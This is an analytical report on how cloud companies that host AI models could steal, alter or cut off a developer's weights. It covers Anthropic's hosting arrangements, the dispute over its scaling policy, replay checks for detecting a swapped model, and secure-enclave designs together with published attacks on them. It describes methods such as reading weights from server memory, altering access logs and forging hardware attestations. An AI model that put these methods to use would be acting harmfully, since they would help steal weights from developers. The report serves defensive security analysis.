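The draft also sets five grades of staff vetting, and the highest involves interviews with employees and their references. People with that clearance would still have to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. The task force doubts that private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

Little of the draft fits the way Amazon or Google runs Claude today. It covers models that a developer uses internally, on a network with no outside connections, but a model that serves the public has to be reachable from the internet. The draft also calls for security requirements in agreements with suppliers and subcontractors, so the developer would have to impose the rules on its host by contract. A developer that depends on its host for scarce chips may have little power to insist.

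The techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems are also at risk, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to cover them. They can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A host's engineers may also learn some of them legitimately when they help a developer adapt its software to the host's chips.

### Outsiders who come in through the host

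Anyone who breaks into a cloud company may gain some of its access to customers' data. In May and June 2023, hackers got into the Microsoft cloud mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) linked the hackers to the Chinese government.

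The hackers had obtained a signing key, the secret that Microsoft's systems use to mark a login pass as genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it work for business and government accounts too, which gave the hackers access to essentially any mailbox on the service.

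The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, because it had paid for a premium service with more detailed logs and had written its own alert to search them. By then the hackers had been in some mailboxes for weeks, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Nine months later Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud companies had security controls Microsoft lacked.

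The case is only a partial guide to the risk for model weights, because the hackers took emails, which are much smaller and which a mail service has to make available to users everywhere. But like the State Department, developers may have data that can be accessed with a secret belonging to the host, and they can search only the logs that the host gives them.

A host's maintenance staff can also create a security risk. In 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems. The department's rules required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States, who had security clearances and entered the foreign engineers' commands for them. Some escorts lacked the expertise to tell whether those commands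 were malicious, and one told ProPublica that they were relying on trust.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that it had described the arrangement to the government. A former Microsoft vice president who helped develop it said that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. However, ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Defense Department, and the plan did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. Microsoft also confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other government customers.

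ProPublica described an opportunity for spies but did not report a theft. The Defense Department, one of the most demanding cloud customers, did not know who was maintaining its systems. Its former chief information officer, John Sherman, said he probably should have known. In September 2025 the department banned cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). An AI developer that wanted similar terms would have to negotiate for them.

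### Changing the model that customers receive

A company that hosts a model could replace it with a smaller or more heavily compressed version, which costs less to run, or retrain the weights slightly so that the model behaves differently on certain subjects. It could also change the instructions that accompany each request, or the filters that block dangerous answers, without altering the weights. Customers would see the same product name and might not notice the change.

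The simplest way to check that the host is running the developer's weights unaltered is a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the whole weights file that changes if any weight changes. This proves little if the host computes it, because the host could report the right number and run something else. The developer could instead send test questions and compare the answers with those from its own copy, but a host that recognised the tests could use the genuine model only for those questions.

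Replaying real traffic is harder to cheat, and the method Rinberg and colleagues developed against hidden weights works here too. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number. If the developer knows the random-number generator's starting value, it can rerun a request on its own machine and should get nearly the same tokens. Small differences between chips cause some mismatches, but a different model causes more of them or less plausible ones. Rinberg and colleagues cite a related technique that could reliably show from 300 tokens of output whether a host had compressed the weights to four bits each.

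Suppose the developer replays a random 1% of responses and detects every altered response among them. A host that altered one response would have a 99% chance of going undetected, and a host that altered 100 would have a 37% chance. Random checks would therefore probably catch a host that gave every customer a cheaper model, but could easily miss one that altered responses for only a few chosen customers.

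The developer also needs the real requests and responses. On rented machines it can select a sample of them without telling the host. On Bedrock it cannot see them, but it could buy the service like any other customer and statistically compare many answers with those of its own model. It could then detect a general difference in the two models' behavior, but it could not verify the answer that a particular customer received.

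### Cutting off the service

A host can also shut down the servers a developer uses. Standard cloud contracts let it suspend customers that miss payments, break its rules or endanger other users, although large developers negotiate their own terms. A contract may also let the host end the agreement at short notice, as SpaceX's do. A host without such a right could still cut off a developer and pay damages later. A court might take months to rule on the dispute, while the developer's customers rely on the service every minute.

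A less drastic method is to delay the developer's new capacity. The host may know a lot about the developer's position when it decides to do this. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), an article from the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn, relays a Reuters report on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. In the draft, Anthropic warned that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how they allocate computing capacity and how hard they promote its models.

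Using several hosts limits the damage if one interrupts service. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that this gives Anthropic more room for error than smaller developers have, but adds that contracted capacity may still lack power and permits. Copying the weights to another host might take minutes, but finding hundreds of thousands of free chips there could take months. Each extra host also means another copy of the weights to protect, which increases the risk of theft.

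### Government orders

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud company that receives a valid warrant must hand over customers' data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the servers are abroad. A court can also forbid the company to tell the customer. Congress had emails and similar records in mind, and it is unclear whether a court would apply the law to model weights. If it did, the government could get the weights from Amazon but not from a venture capital firm such as Sequoia, which doesn't store them. A host that had only an encrypted copy and no key could not provide usable weights.

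Other governments can pressure the host's local staff. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces.

#### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government came close to cutting Anthropic off from the cloud companies that host its models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Department refused to accept restrictions. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Federal rules define this as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and the government had previously aimed the designation at foreign suppliers.

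Hegseth said that contractors and suppliers to the US military could not work with Anthropic, according to Communicate Online's *Google, Microsoft continue non-defense work with Anthropic after Pentagon blacklist*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so his statement, read literally, would have forced each of them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose models they hosted and whose shares they owned. If all three had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing capacity and its main sales partners.

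The formal notice, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, appears to have been narrower. Dario Amodei said that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, as Fortune (2026) reported. The hosts adopted a similar reading:

- **Microsoft** said its lawyers had concluded that Claude could stay available to every customer except the Defense Department, and that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. It gave this statement to CNN, whose report appeared on the website of the television station KQ2.
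- **Google** understood that the decision did not prevent non-defence work with Anthropic, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026).
- **Amazon** said customers could continue using Claude for work unconnected with the department, and that it was helping defence customers move to alternatives on its cloud.

Claude stayed on Microsoft's Foundry, Google's Vertex AI, Amazon's Bedrock and GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government customers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

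All three companies had financial reasons to prefer the narrow reading of the order, since it protected their shares in Anthropic, their income from hosting Claude and their military contracts. Their response is therefore poor evidence that investors will defend a developer when doing so is against their financial interests. A host with no shares might have done the same to keep Anthropic as a customer. The three companies did stop offering Claude for the work they thought the order covered.

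In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Amazon, which operates Claude on Bedrock, has some of the same ability.

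In June 2026 the government went further and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as the legal publication Lawfare (2026) recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic could remove the models from its own service, but where a cloud company operated them, it also needed that company's cooperation. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he expected a settlement within 48 hours and another clash six weeks later. The models returned on 1 July.

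## Whether part-ownership makes theft by the host more or less likely

Amazon could copy Claude's weights more easily than almost any outsider. But it owns about a seventh of Anthropic, so it would bear part of the damage a theft did to the company. This gives Amazon a reason not to steal the weights. The strength of that reason depends on how the damage compares with what Amazon could gain from the weights and what it would lose if anyone found out.

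### The host's calculation

Suppose a host steals a developer's weights and uses them to improve its own products. Four quantities matter:

- **G** is the host's gain.
- **L** is the fall in the developer's value.
- **s** is the fraction of the developer that the host owns.
- **P** is the expected penalty: the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of getting caught, including fines, damages and lost customers.

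The theft pays if G > P + sL. A host with no shares needs only G > P.

If a host owns 14% of the developer and a theft destroys $100 billion of the developer's value, the host bears $14 billion of the loss and the other shareholders bear $86 billion. To be worthwhile, the theft has to bring in $14 billion more than it would have to for a host with no shares. The $100 billion figure is invented and equals about 9% of Anthropic's value at its offering price.

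Some of the host's gain from theft comes from customers who leave the developer, so its gain is tied to the developer's loss. If the host owns a share s of the developer and captures a fraction k of the developer's loss L, theft pays when (k − s)L is greater than the penalty P. With k at 50%, the host in the example gains $50 billion and loses $14 billion through its shares, for a net gain of $36 billion before any penalty. With k at 10%, it loses $4 billion even if nobody finds out. A 14% stake therefore deters theft on its own only when the host captures less than 14% of what the developer loses. Otherwise, deterrence also requires a penalty at least as large as the host's net gain.

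In practice, a host that stole Claude might gain only a small part of what Anthropic lost. It could not sell the model openly, so it would have to study it in private or use it to train its own models. Some of the customers who left Anthropic would go to other AI companies instead of the host.

SpaceX has no announced stake in Anthropic, so on this calculation only the penalty would deter it from stealing the weights. That penalty includes losing a tenant that pays it about $5 billion a quarter. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI should make it more careful than Amazon, but its licence already lets it use OpenAI's weights, so it would gain little by stealing them.

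The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker. An engineer who sells the weights to a third party bears none of the employer's investment loss. An executive whose career depends on the host's own AI products may care more about G than about losses on an investment that another department manages.

### What else comes with the shares

A large investor that is also a supplier may learn a lot about a developer, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus. That knowledge might help the host avoid the developer's monitoring, and it would make stolen weights more useful because the host would already know how to run them. But a host that can learn a developer's methods legitimately has less need to steal them.

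A host that competes with the developer has more to gain from stealing its weights. Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, and Amazon and Microsoft have models of their own, whereas a venture capital firm could do little with a copy of Claude. Amazon's stake in OpenAI would also offset some of its loss if value moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. For every dollar that moved, Amazon would lose about 15 cents on its Anthropic stake and gain about 5 cents on its OpenAI stake.

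A developer that discovered a theft might hesitate to act on it. Anthropic, for example, would have to accuse a company that supplies its chips, sells its models and owns its shares. Theft would presumably be a serious enough breach to let Anthropic end a cloud contract, but Anthropic would still have to find replacement chips during a shortage. It might prefer to settle quietly, which would reduce the host's expected penalty. But a settlement would not stop prosecutors from bringing charges, or the host's other cloud customers from leaving, if the theft became public.

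Most of these effects come from hosting and competition, and would remain if Amazon sold its shares. Owning shares probably makes Amazon somewhat less likely to decide to steal the weights, but the penalty for theft is a stronger deterrent.

### What Anthropic promised

In November 2025 a public argument began over whether Anthropic had promised to protect Claude from its own hosts. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. It set a security standard called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, for models with certain dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. Under this standard Anthropic was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed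 which attackers it meant:

| Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | State-backed programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| Corporate espionage teams | "Sophisticated" insiders |
| Internal employees, apart from the excluded insiders | Insiders whom a state has compromised |
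| State-backed programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

A footnote in the policy defined a sophisticated insider as an insider who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights", but it did not define "insider". The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

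Anthropic had added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in the May 2025 version. The previous one had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

### Habryka's argument and Anthropic's replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams must cover the ones at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers could use Claude in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, so its weights were presumably in many of their ordinary data centres. If a senior executive approved, an espionage team could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice. With unlimited physical access to that machine, a competent team could then read the weights from its memory.

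Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy. He mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything. He did not call the apparent violation reckless, and said he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world.

His evidence was weakest on Microsoft. Claude on Microsoft's Foundry service at first ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure, but he assumed that the weights were going to many Microsoft data centres. He based this on Microsoft's announcement, the day he published, that it would offer Claude. He also guessed that Microsoft's weaker security would let in a wider set of attackers, but said he was not confident of this.

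Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, that "cloud environments are no different", and that it had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with an executive's support, and agreed that Anthropic would be keeping its promise if so. According to Habryka, Clinton then answered briefly that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern.

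Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, gave the same answer publicly, writing that the threat was outside the policy's scope because of that change. These answers are compatible with Clinton's first one but make it less reassuring, because Anthropic could apply the same standard in every data centre without that standard covering theft by a host's executives.

#### Who counts as an insider

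Karnofsky's answer works only if "insiders" can include people at another company. He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition seemed to him to support a broad reading. He also argued that people with authorised access pose similar security problems whoever employs them. Another commenter found mixed evidence in RAND's report on securing model weights. One passage gave company employees as an example of insiders, which implies there are others, but almost every other passage mentioned only employees.

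Habryka replied that he had asked between 5 and 15 people and that nobody outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He estimated that this reading would make 2,000–3,000 people sophisticated insiders, and said that he and the people he asked had expected 50–100. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure. He said he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber outsiders in the category.

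Karnofsky acknowledged that he was counting people with permission to access the weights, while Habryka was counting anyone who could get at the machines. The footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which fits Habryka's count better. Karnofsky said that, even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy used those words.

Under this concession, an Amazon data-centre manager with physical access but no permission to use the weights would no longer count as a sophisticated insider, so the policy would cover theft by that manager. Karnofsky accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people. He also said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka doubted that the protection was that good.

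Another commenter sided with the hosts on this point, citing Nitro, a system Amazon designed to keep its own staff from accessing customers' data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the May 2025 change by referring to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Anthropic would hardly have used that phrase if it had meant to exclude the staff of three of the world's largest companies.

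One of Habryka's supporting arguments is weaker. He rejected the idea that the hosts might fall under the exclusion for about ten highly capable non-state groups, partly because they could steal from their own data centres without using unknown software flaws. But that exclusion depends on what a group can do, regardless of the method it uses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could plausibly be three of the ten, although neither Clinton nor Karnofsky made this argument in public.

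Karnofsky's argument from the policy's purpose is stronger. He was mainly worried about terrorists, acting alone or in small groups, who might use a model to build weapons. If Google secretly copied Claude to improve Gemini, the theft would harm Anthropic's business without giving terrorists a new tool, at least as long as Google kept the copy secure. He acknowledged that theft by a host could matter more once models became more capable.

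Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral judge would accept his reading. Neither persuaded the other, but Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

### Would a cloud company try it?

Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. These were guesses, and a year without a scandal would barely test them, because at 6% no attempt is by far the most likely outcome, and a company that succeeded would keep the theft secret.

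The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even this estimate was far too high. In an exchange on Twitter, he argued that being caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the theft could help it. He said the theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives would go to prison, and the company would suffer permanent damage. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team spying on its own American customers at about zero.

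Habryka agreed that theft looked like a bad bet at the time, but described conditions that might make it a good one. If 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing the weights raises its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is 3% of Microsoft's value (30% × 10%). If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the theft is profitable in expectation as long as exposure would cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value, because a 10% chance of losing 30% is an expected loss of 3%.

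Habryka compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which showed that executives sometimes commit serious crimes under pressure. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value within days after the scandal broke in 2015. A similar fall would make the theft Habryka imagined a slightly bad bet, and a higher chance of getting caught would make it a terrible one. A corporate theft takes several people to carry out and more to use the results, and any of them could report it.

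With the same numbers, a host worth $3 trillion would gain 3%, or $90 billion, from the theft. If it owns 14% of the developer and the theft destroys $100 billion of the developer's value, its net gain falls to $76 billion. At a 10% chance of getting caught, exposure would then have to cost the host about $760 billion to deter it, or 25% of its value instead of 30%. A modest increase in the chance of getting caught, from 10% to 12%, would lower the threshold to the same 25% for a host with no shares.

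Hodak objected to this kind of arithmetic altogether, arguing that executives do not weigh the risk of prison against the share price. That is probably true of most executives, and it makes theft less likely than the formula suggests. Habryka answered that the Volkswagen executives had also risked prison and, as far as he could tell, had much less to gain.

### What the policy requires now

Version 2.2 had a rule for disputes like this one. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. That update, on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains the list of attackers or a definition of insiders.

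The policy also no longer includes the clause about partners' environments, so it sets no requirement specifically for third-party hosts. Two general commitments still affect them. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, and its Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. But the policy now contains much less text that a reviewer can check a hosting contract against.

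The policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, these recommendations call for protection against theft even by users whom leading states support, and for controls that bind a developer's own chief executive. Under the recommendations, though, companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Google and Microsoft, which are obvious candidates, joined such a regime, a developer could follow the recommendations in full without protecting its weights from them.

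Anthropic now puts more of the detail into regular risk reports. Its February 2026 report repeats the disputed definition of sophisticated insiders almost word for word, again without settling whether a host's staff can be insiders. The report also lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which both required ASL-3 protections, as available through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

The report describes several controls on access to the weights. A second employee must approve each request for them, only Anthropic-managed devices can log in to the systems that contain them, and cloud storage rules stop anyone from writing them to locations outside Anthropic's security perimeter. These controls would hinder a hacker or a dishonest Anthropic employee but would do much less against a host, because the storage rules run on the cloud company's software and a technician can read a machine's memory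 without logging in to Anthropic's systems.

In October 2026, Anthropic updated its safety roadmap to add goals for the physical security of data centres, with a target date of July 2027. It said physical security mattered more as it built its own data centres and ran more of its models directly on bare machines. It still hopes and expects to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

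Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the roadmap and risk reports for improving transparency but noted that they rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It also judged that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. By that standard, dropping the promise about corporate espionage may have been an improvement, though it leaves Anthropic with no public commitment to protect Claude's weights from the companies that host them.

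## Encryption and secure hardware as protection against the host

Even if weights are encrypted in the host's storage and on its network, the host can still read them while ordinary chips process them. Homomorphic encryption would prevent this by allowing calculations on data that stays encrypted. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a report by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, the method is not yet practical at the scale and speed AI models need.

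Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The hardware decrypts the weights only inside a protected area called a secure enclave, which the host's software cannot read. Cloud servers normally run a hypervisor, a program that divides the machine among customers and has full access to their memory. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts each customer's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and it detects tampering, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). The host can still cut off a developer by switching off the machine.

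### How the weights reach the enclave

The design in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic report works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, copies the encrypted file to the host's storage and leaves the key on a key server.
2. The host starts a small program, the loader, in an enclave. The hardware measures the software as it starts, which means computing a digital fingerprint of it.
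3. The loader creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the loader has the private key that opens it.
4. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the fingerprints and the loader's public key. A verifier can trace the signature back to the hardware's manufacturer.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software the developer approved.
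6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it. The host passes this message along but cannot open it.
7. The loader decrypts the weights inside the enclave and hands them to the AI chips.

If the host changes even one line of the loader, the fingerprint changes and the key server refuses to release the key. This makes the loader a good place for other safeguards. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the report, suggests limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold readable weights. If an attested loader enforces this limit, the host can't lift it unnoticed, as it could if the limit were set on its own network equipment.

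An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A loader with a hidden instruction to send out the weights would still produce a valid attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the developer and the host to be able to read the loader's source code, build it separately, and get identical programs. On a managed service such as Bedrock, the developer would have to approve every new version of the software that handles its weights, which Amazon might find slow and intrusive.

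The developer also has to decide where to keep the key. The host's key-management service is the most convenient place, but the host has physical and network access to it and could bypass its rules. A key server on the developer's machines avoids this, but it is hard to build securely and has to communicate over an outside network. The developer can also generate the key inside an enclave and never let it leave. In the report's interpretation, RAND's two highest security levels require this, along with enclaves that resist physical attacks.

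### What providers lacked in 2025

Anthropic said the design was early research and that it was too soon to predict what it would offer. Not every AI chip fully supported confidential computing, and there was no well-established way for a server's processor to share encrypted memory with an AI chip. As a workaround, Anthropic was developing a loader that would run in its own virtual machine, a part of the server that the hypervisor isolates. The loader would accept only programs that several engineers had reviewed.

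But the hypervisor belongs to the host. Anthropic wrote that it would "rely on our compute providers to maintain security" in the data centre and the hypervisor until the hardware improved. The workaround would therefore make theft harder for a hacker or an Anthropic employee, but Anthropic would still have to trust Amazon and Google. This supports Habryka's later doubt that Claude was safe from the companies hosting it.

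The report also covers only inference. A developer that trains a model on a host's unprotected chips exposes the weights before inference begins, and an insecure backup would expose them too.

### Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware in 2026

Nvidia's recent chips have confidential computing built in. The server's main processor, from Intel or AMD, runs one enclave and the Nvidia chip runs another, and the two processors encrypt the traffic between them. On the newer Blackwell chips, the system can also encrypt traffic between AI chips, which matters because a large model is spread across several. In June 2026, Google Cloud made its Confidential Space service generally available on the older Nvidia Hopper chips and offered a preview of confidential machines with Blackwell chips, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026).

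Estimates of how much the protection slows computation vary widely. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same server with the protection on and off. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested Nvidia's older H100 chip, as did *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

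| Study | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on Blackwell, well configured | About 1–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on Blackwell, poorly configured or with unsuitable work | 30–40% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight Blackwell chips | 10–13% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Inference on H100 | 4–8% less output |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | Inference on H100 | About 21–30% longer waits |

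For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on inference, a 2% loss costs $200 million and a 25% loss costs $2.5 billion. The lowest figures come from researchers at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing firm with an interest in showing that protection is cheap. Their explanation of the gap is plausible, though. The chips calculate as fast as before, but encrypting the messages between them adds delay, so software that sends fewer messages loses less time. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in many servers, but the researchers tested only a single server and did not measure the delay from encrypting traffic between servers.

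They also assumed that the protection works. Outsiders have trouble checking this because Nvidia's system is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, according to the security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs, do not yet support confidential computing, according to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Google has built a partial substitute for use in Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on users' private data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" with properties comparable to an enclave's. Administrators cannot log in to it, and it runs only approved software. The service is meant to keep users' data from Google's staff, and Google's internal systems check the attestations. Google has not described it as a way to keep another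 developer's weights from Google.

Amazon relies on Nitro, which combines dedicated hardware with a minimal hypervisor. AWS says Nitro also keeps AWS staff out of servers with Trainium chips. Since September 2025, customers have been able to check which software is running on these servers before releasing a key (AWS, 2025). The feature works with Amazon's own key-management service, the convenient arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned about.

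In 2026 Amazon added a mathematical proof that part of the hypervisor keeps customers' data separate. The proof covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes the hardware works correctly. The proof is good evidence against a programming mistake, but it cannot show that Amazon installed the verified software on a particular server, or that nobody altered the hardware.

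The speed tests above did not include TPUs or Trainium. Jang notes that Anthropic trains and runs models on both, as well as on Nvidia chips. Enclaves on the Nvidia machines would not protect the copies of the weights on TPUs and Trainium.

### When the host also designs the chip

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that secure enclaves separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. A customer who distrusts Microsoft's cloud can rely on Intel to secure the chip, and Intel has no access to Microsoft's buildings. When an investor designs the AI chips in its own data centres, the same company both runs and secures them.

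| Machines | Who vouches for the hardware | Who runs the building |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips at Google | Nvidia, with Intel or AMD | Google |
| TPUs at Google | Google | Google |
| TPUs at another company's site | Presumably Google | The other company |
| Trainium chips at Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |

A signature on an attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that controls the signing keys. Amazon could sign a statement that an unprotected machine was protected. None of the seven steps would detect the false statement, so Anthropic's key server would find a genuine signature and the expected fingerprints, and would send the key.

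With Nvidia chips, the host would need help from Nvidia or the processor's designer to do the same, or would have to break their hardware. Nvidia doesn't hold the weights, so neither it nor the host could take them alone by this route. Anthropic's plan to use TPUs in other companies' data centres would restore some of this separation between chip designer and host, but would also add more hosts.

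Attestation by a single company still has value. A dishonest Amazon technician cannot produce a false signature without closely guarded keys, and neither can most hackers. A forgery would need the cooperation of specialists who could later testify about it. Amazon also sells the same assurance to banks and governments, so exposure of a forgery would damage far more than its relationship with Anthropic. In the earlier calculation, attestation raises the expected penalty for theft, but theft remains possible if the host's executives decide on it.

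### Audits, published software and separate key holders

Outside auditors can check some of the host's claims. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). Ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the review, which covered the TPU platform but not the AMD-based part of the system (NCC Group, 2025). NCC Group also reviewed Amazon's Nitro claims in 2023. Such audits can find weak designs and careless mistakes, but they describe the system as it was when the auditors saw it, and the company under review usually pays for them.

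Protection is stronger when another company has a continuing role. Confidential Space can use Intel's verification service instead of Google's to check attestations. NCC Group (2025) examined a version that used Intel's service and stored its encrypted data at Amazon, and concluded that customers no longer had to place implicit trust in Google. That conclusion concerns interference through Google's normal operations, and it still depends on the processor resisting attacks by whoever has physical possession of it.

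Apple has gone further than any AI developer in public. In June 2026 it announced that it would run some of its AI features on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, under conditions set out in Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*:

- For components that could leak users' data, at least two unrelated companies' hardware must vouch for the software.
- Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, so nobody can quietly add or swap one.
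- Apple controls the software and publishes all of it in runnable form for researchers to inspect.

According to Lugani and Narjala, Google also helped write an open-source version of the host software as part of the arrangement. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer of 2026, so the announcement is better evidence of what a host will agree to than of how well the protections work. Apple wanted to protect its users' data rather than model weights, but the same rules would suit a developer that distrusts its host, and Google's agreement makes it harder for a cloud company to call them impractical. A developer with less bargaining power than Apple might still fail to get them, and on TPUs or Trainium it would first need a second company able to vouch for the hardware.

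A third possibility is to split the key between two independent key servers so that neither could release it alone. Anthropic has considered letting other parties run such servers and check the trusted code. Both servers would rely on the machine's attestation, so a convincing false attestation would obtain both halves of the key. The servers would still create records that the host could not erase. If Anthropic rented 1,000 machines and the servers recorded 1,001 active ones, Anthropic would know that something was wrong. It could not tell from the count whether the host had read the weights from one of the 1,000 approved machines.

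Attestations also don't show where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) proposes tying each attestation to other evidence from the same physical machine, to show that the machine is in a trusted data centre. This would expose someone who falsely claimed to be running in Google's cloud, but it would not protect a developer against Google itself, because the method assumes that the data centre is safe.

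### Attacks on secure hardware

Researchers broke several of these protections in 2025 and 2026. The host already has the access that each of the attacks below required.

| Attack | Access needed | What failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to the server | Secrecy of data in Intel's SGX enclaves on servers with older memory | Intel: outside the scope of its protection |
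| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Secrecy and attestation on current Intel and AMD processors; attestation of Nvidia chips | Intel and AMD: out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
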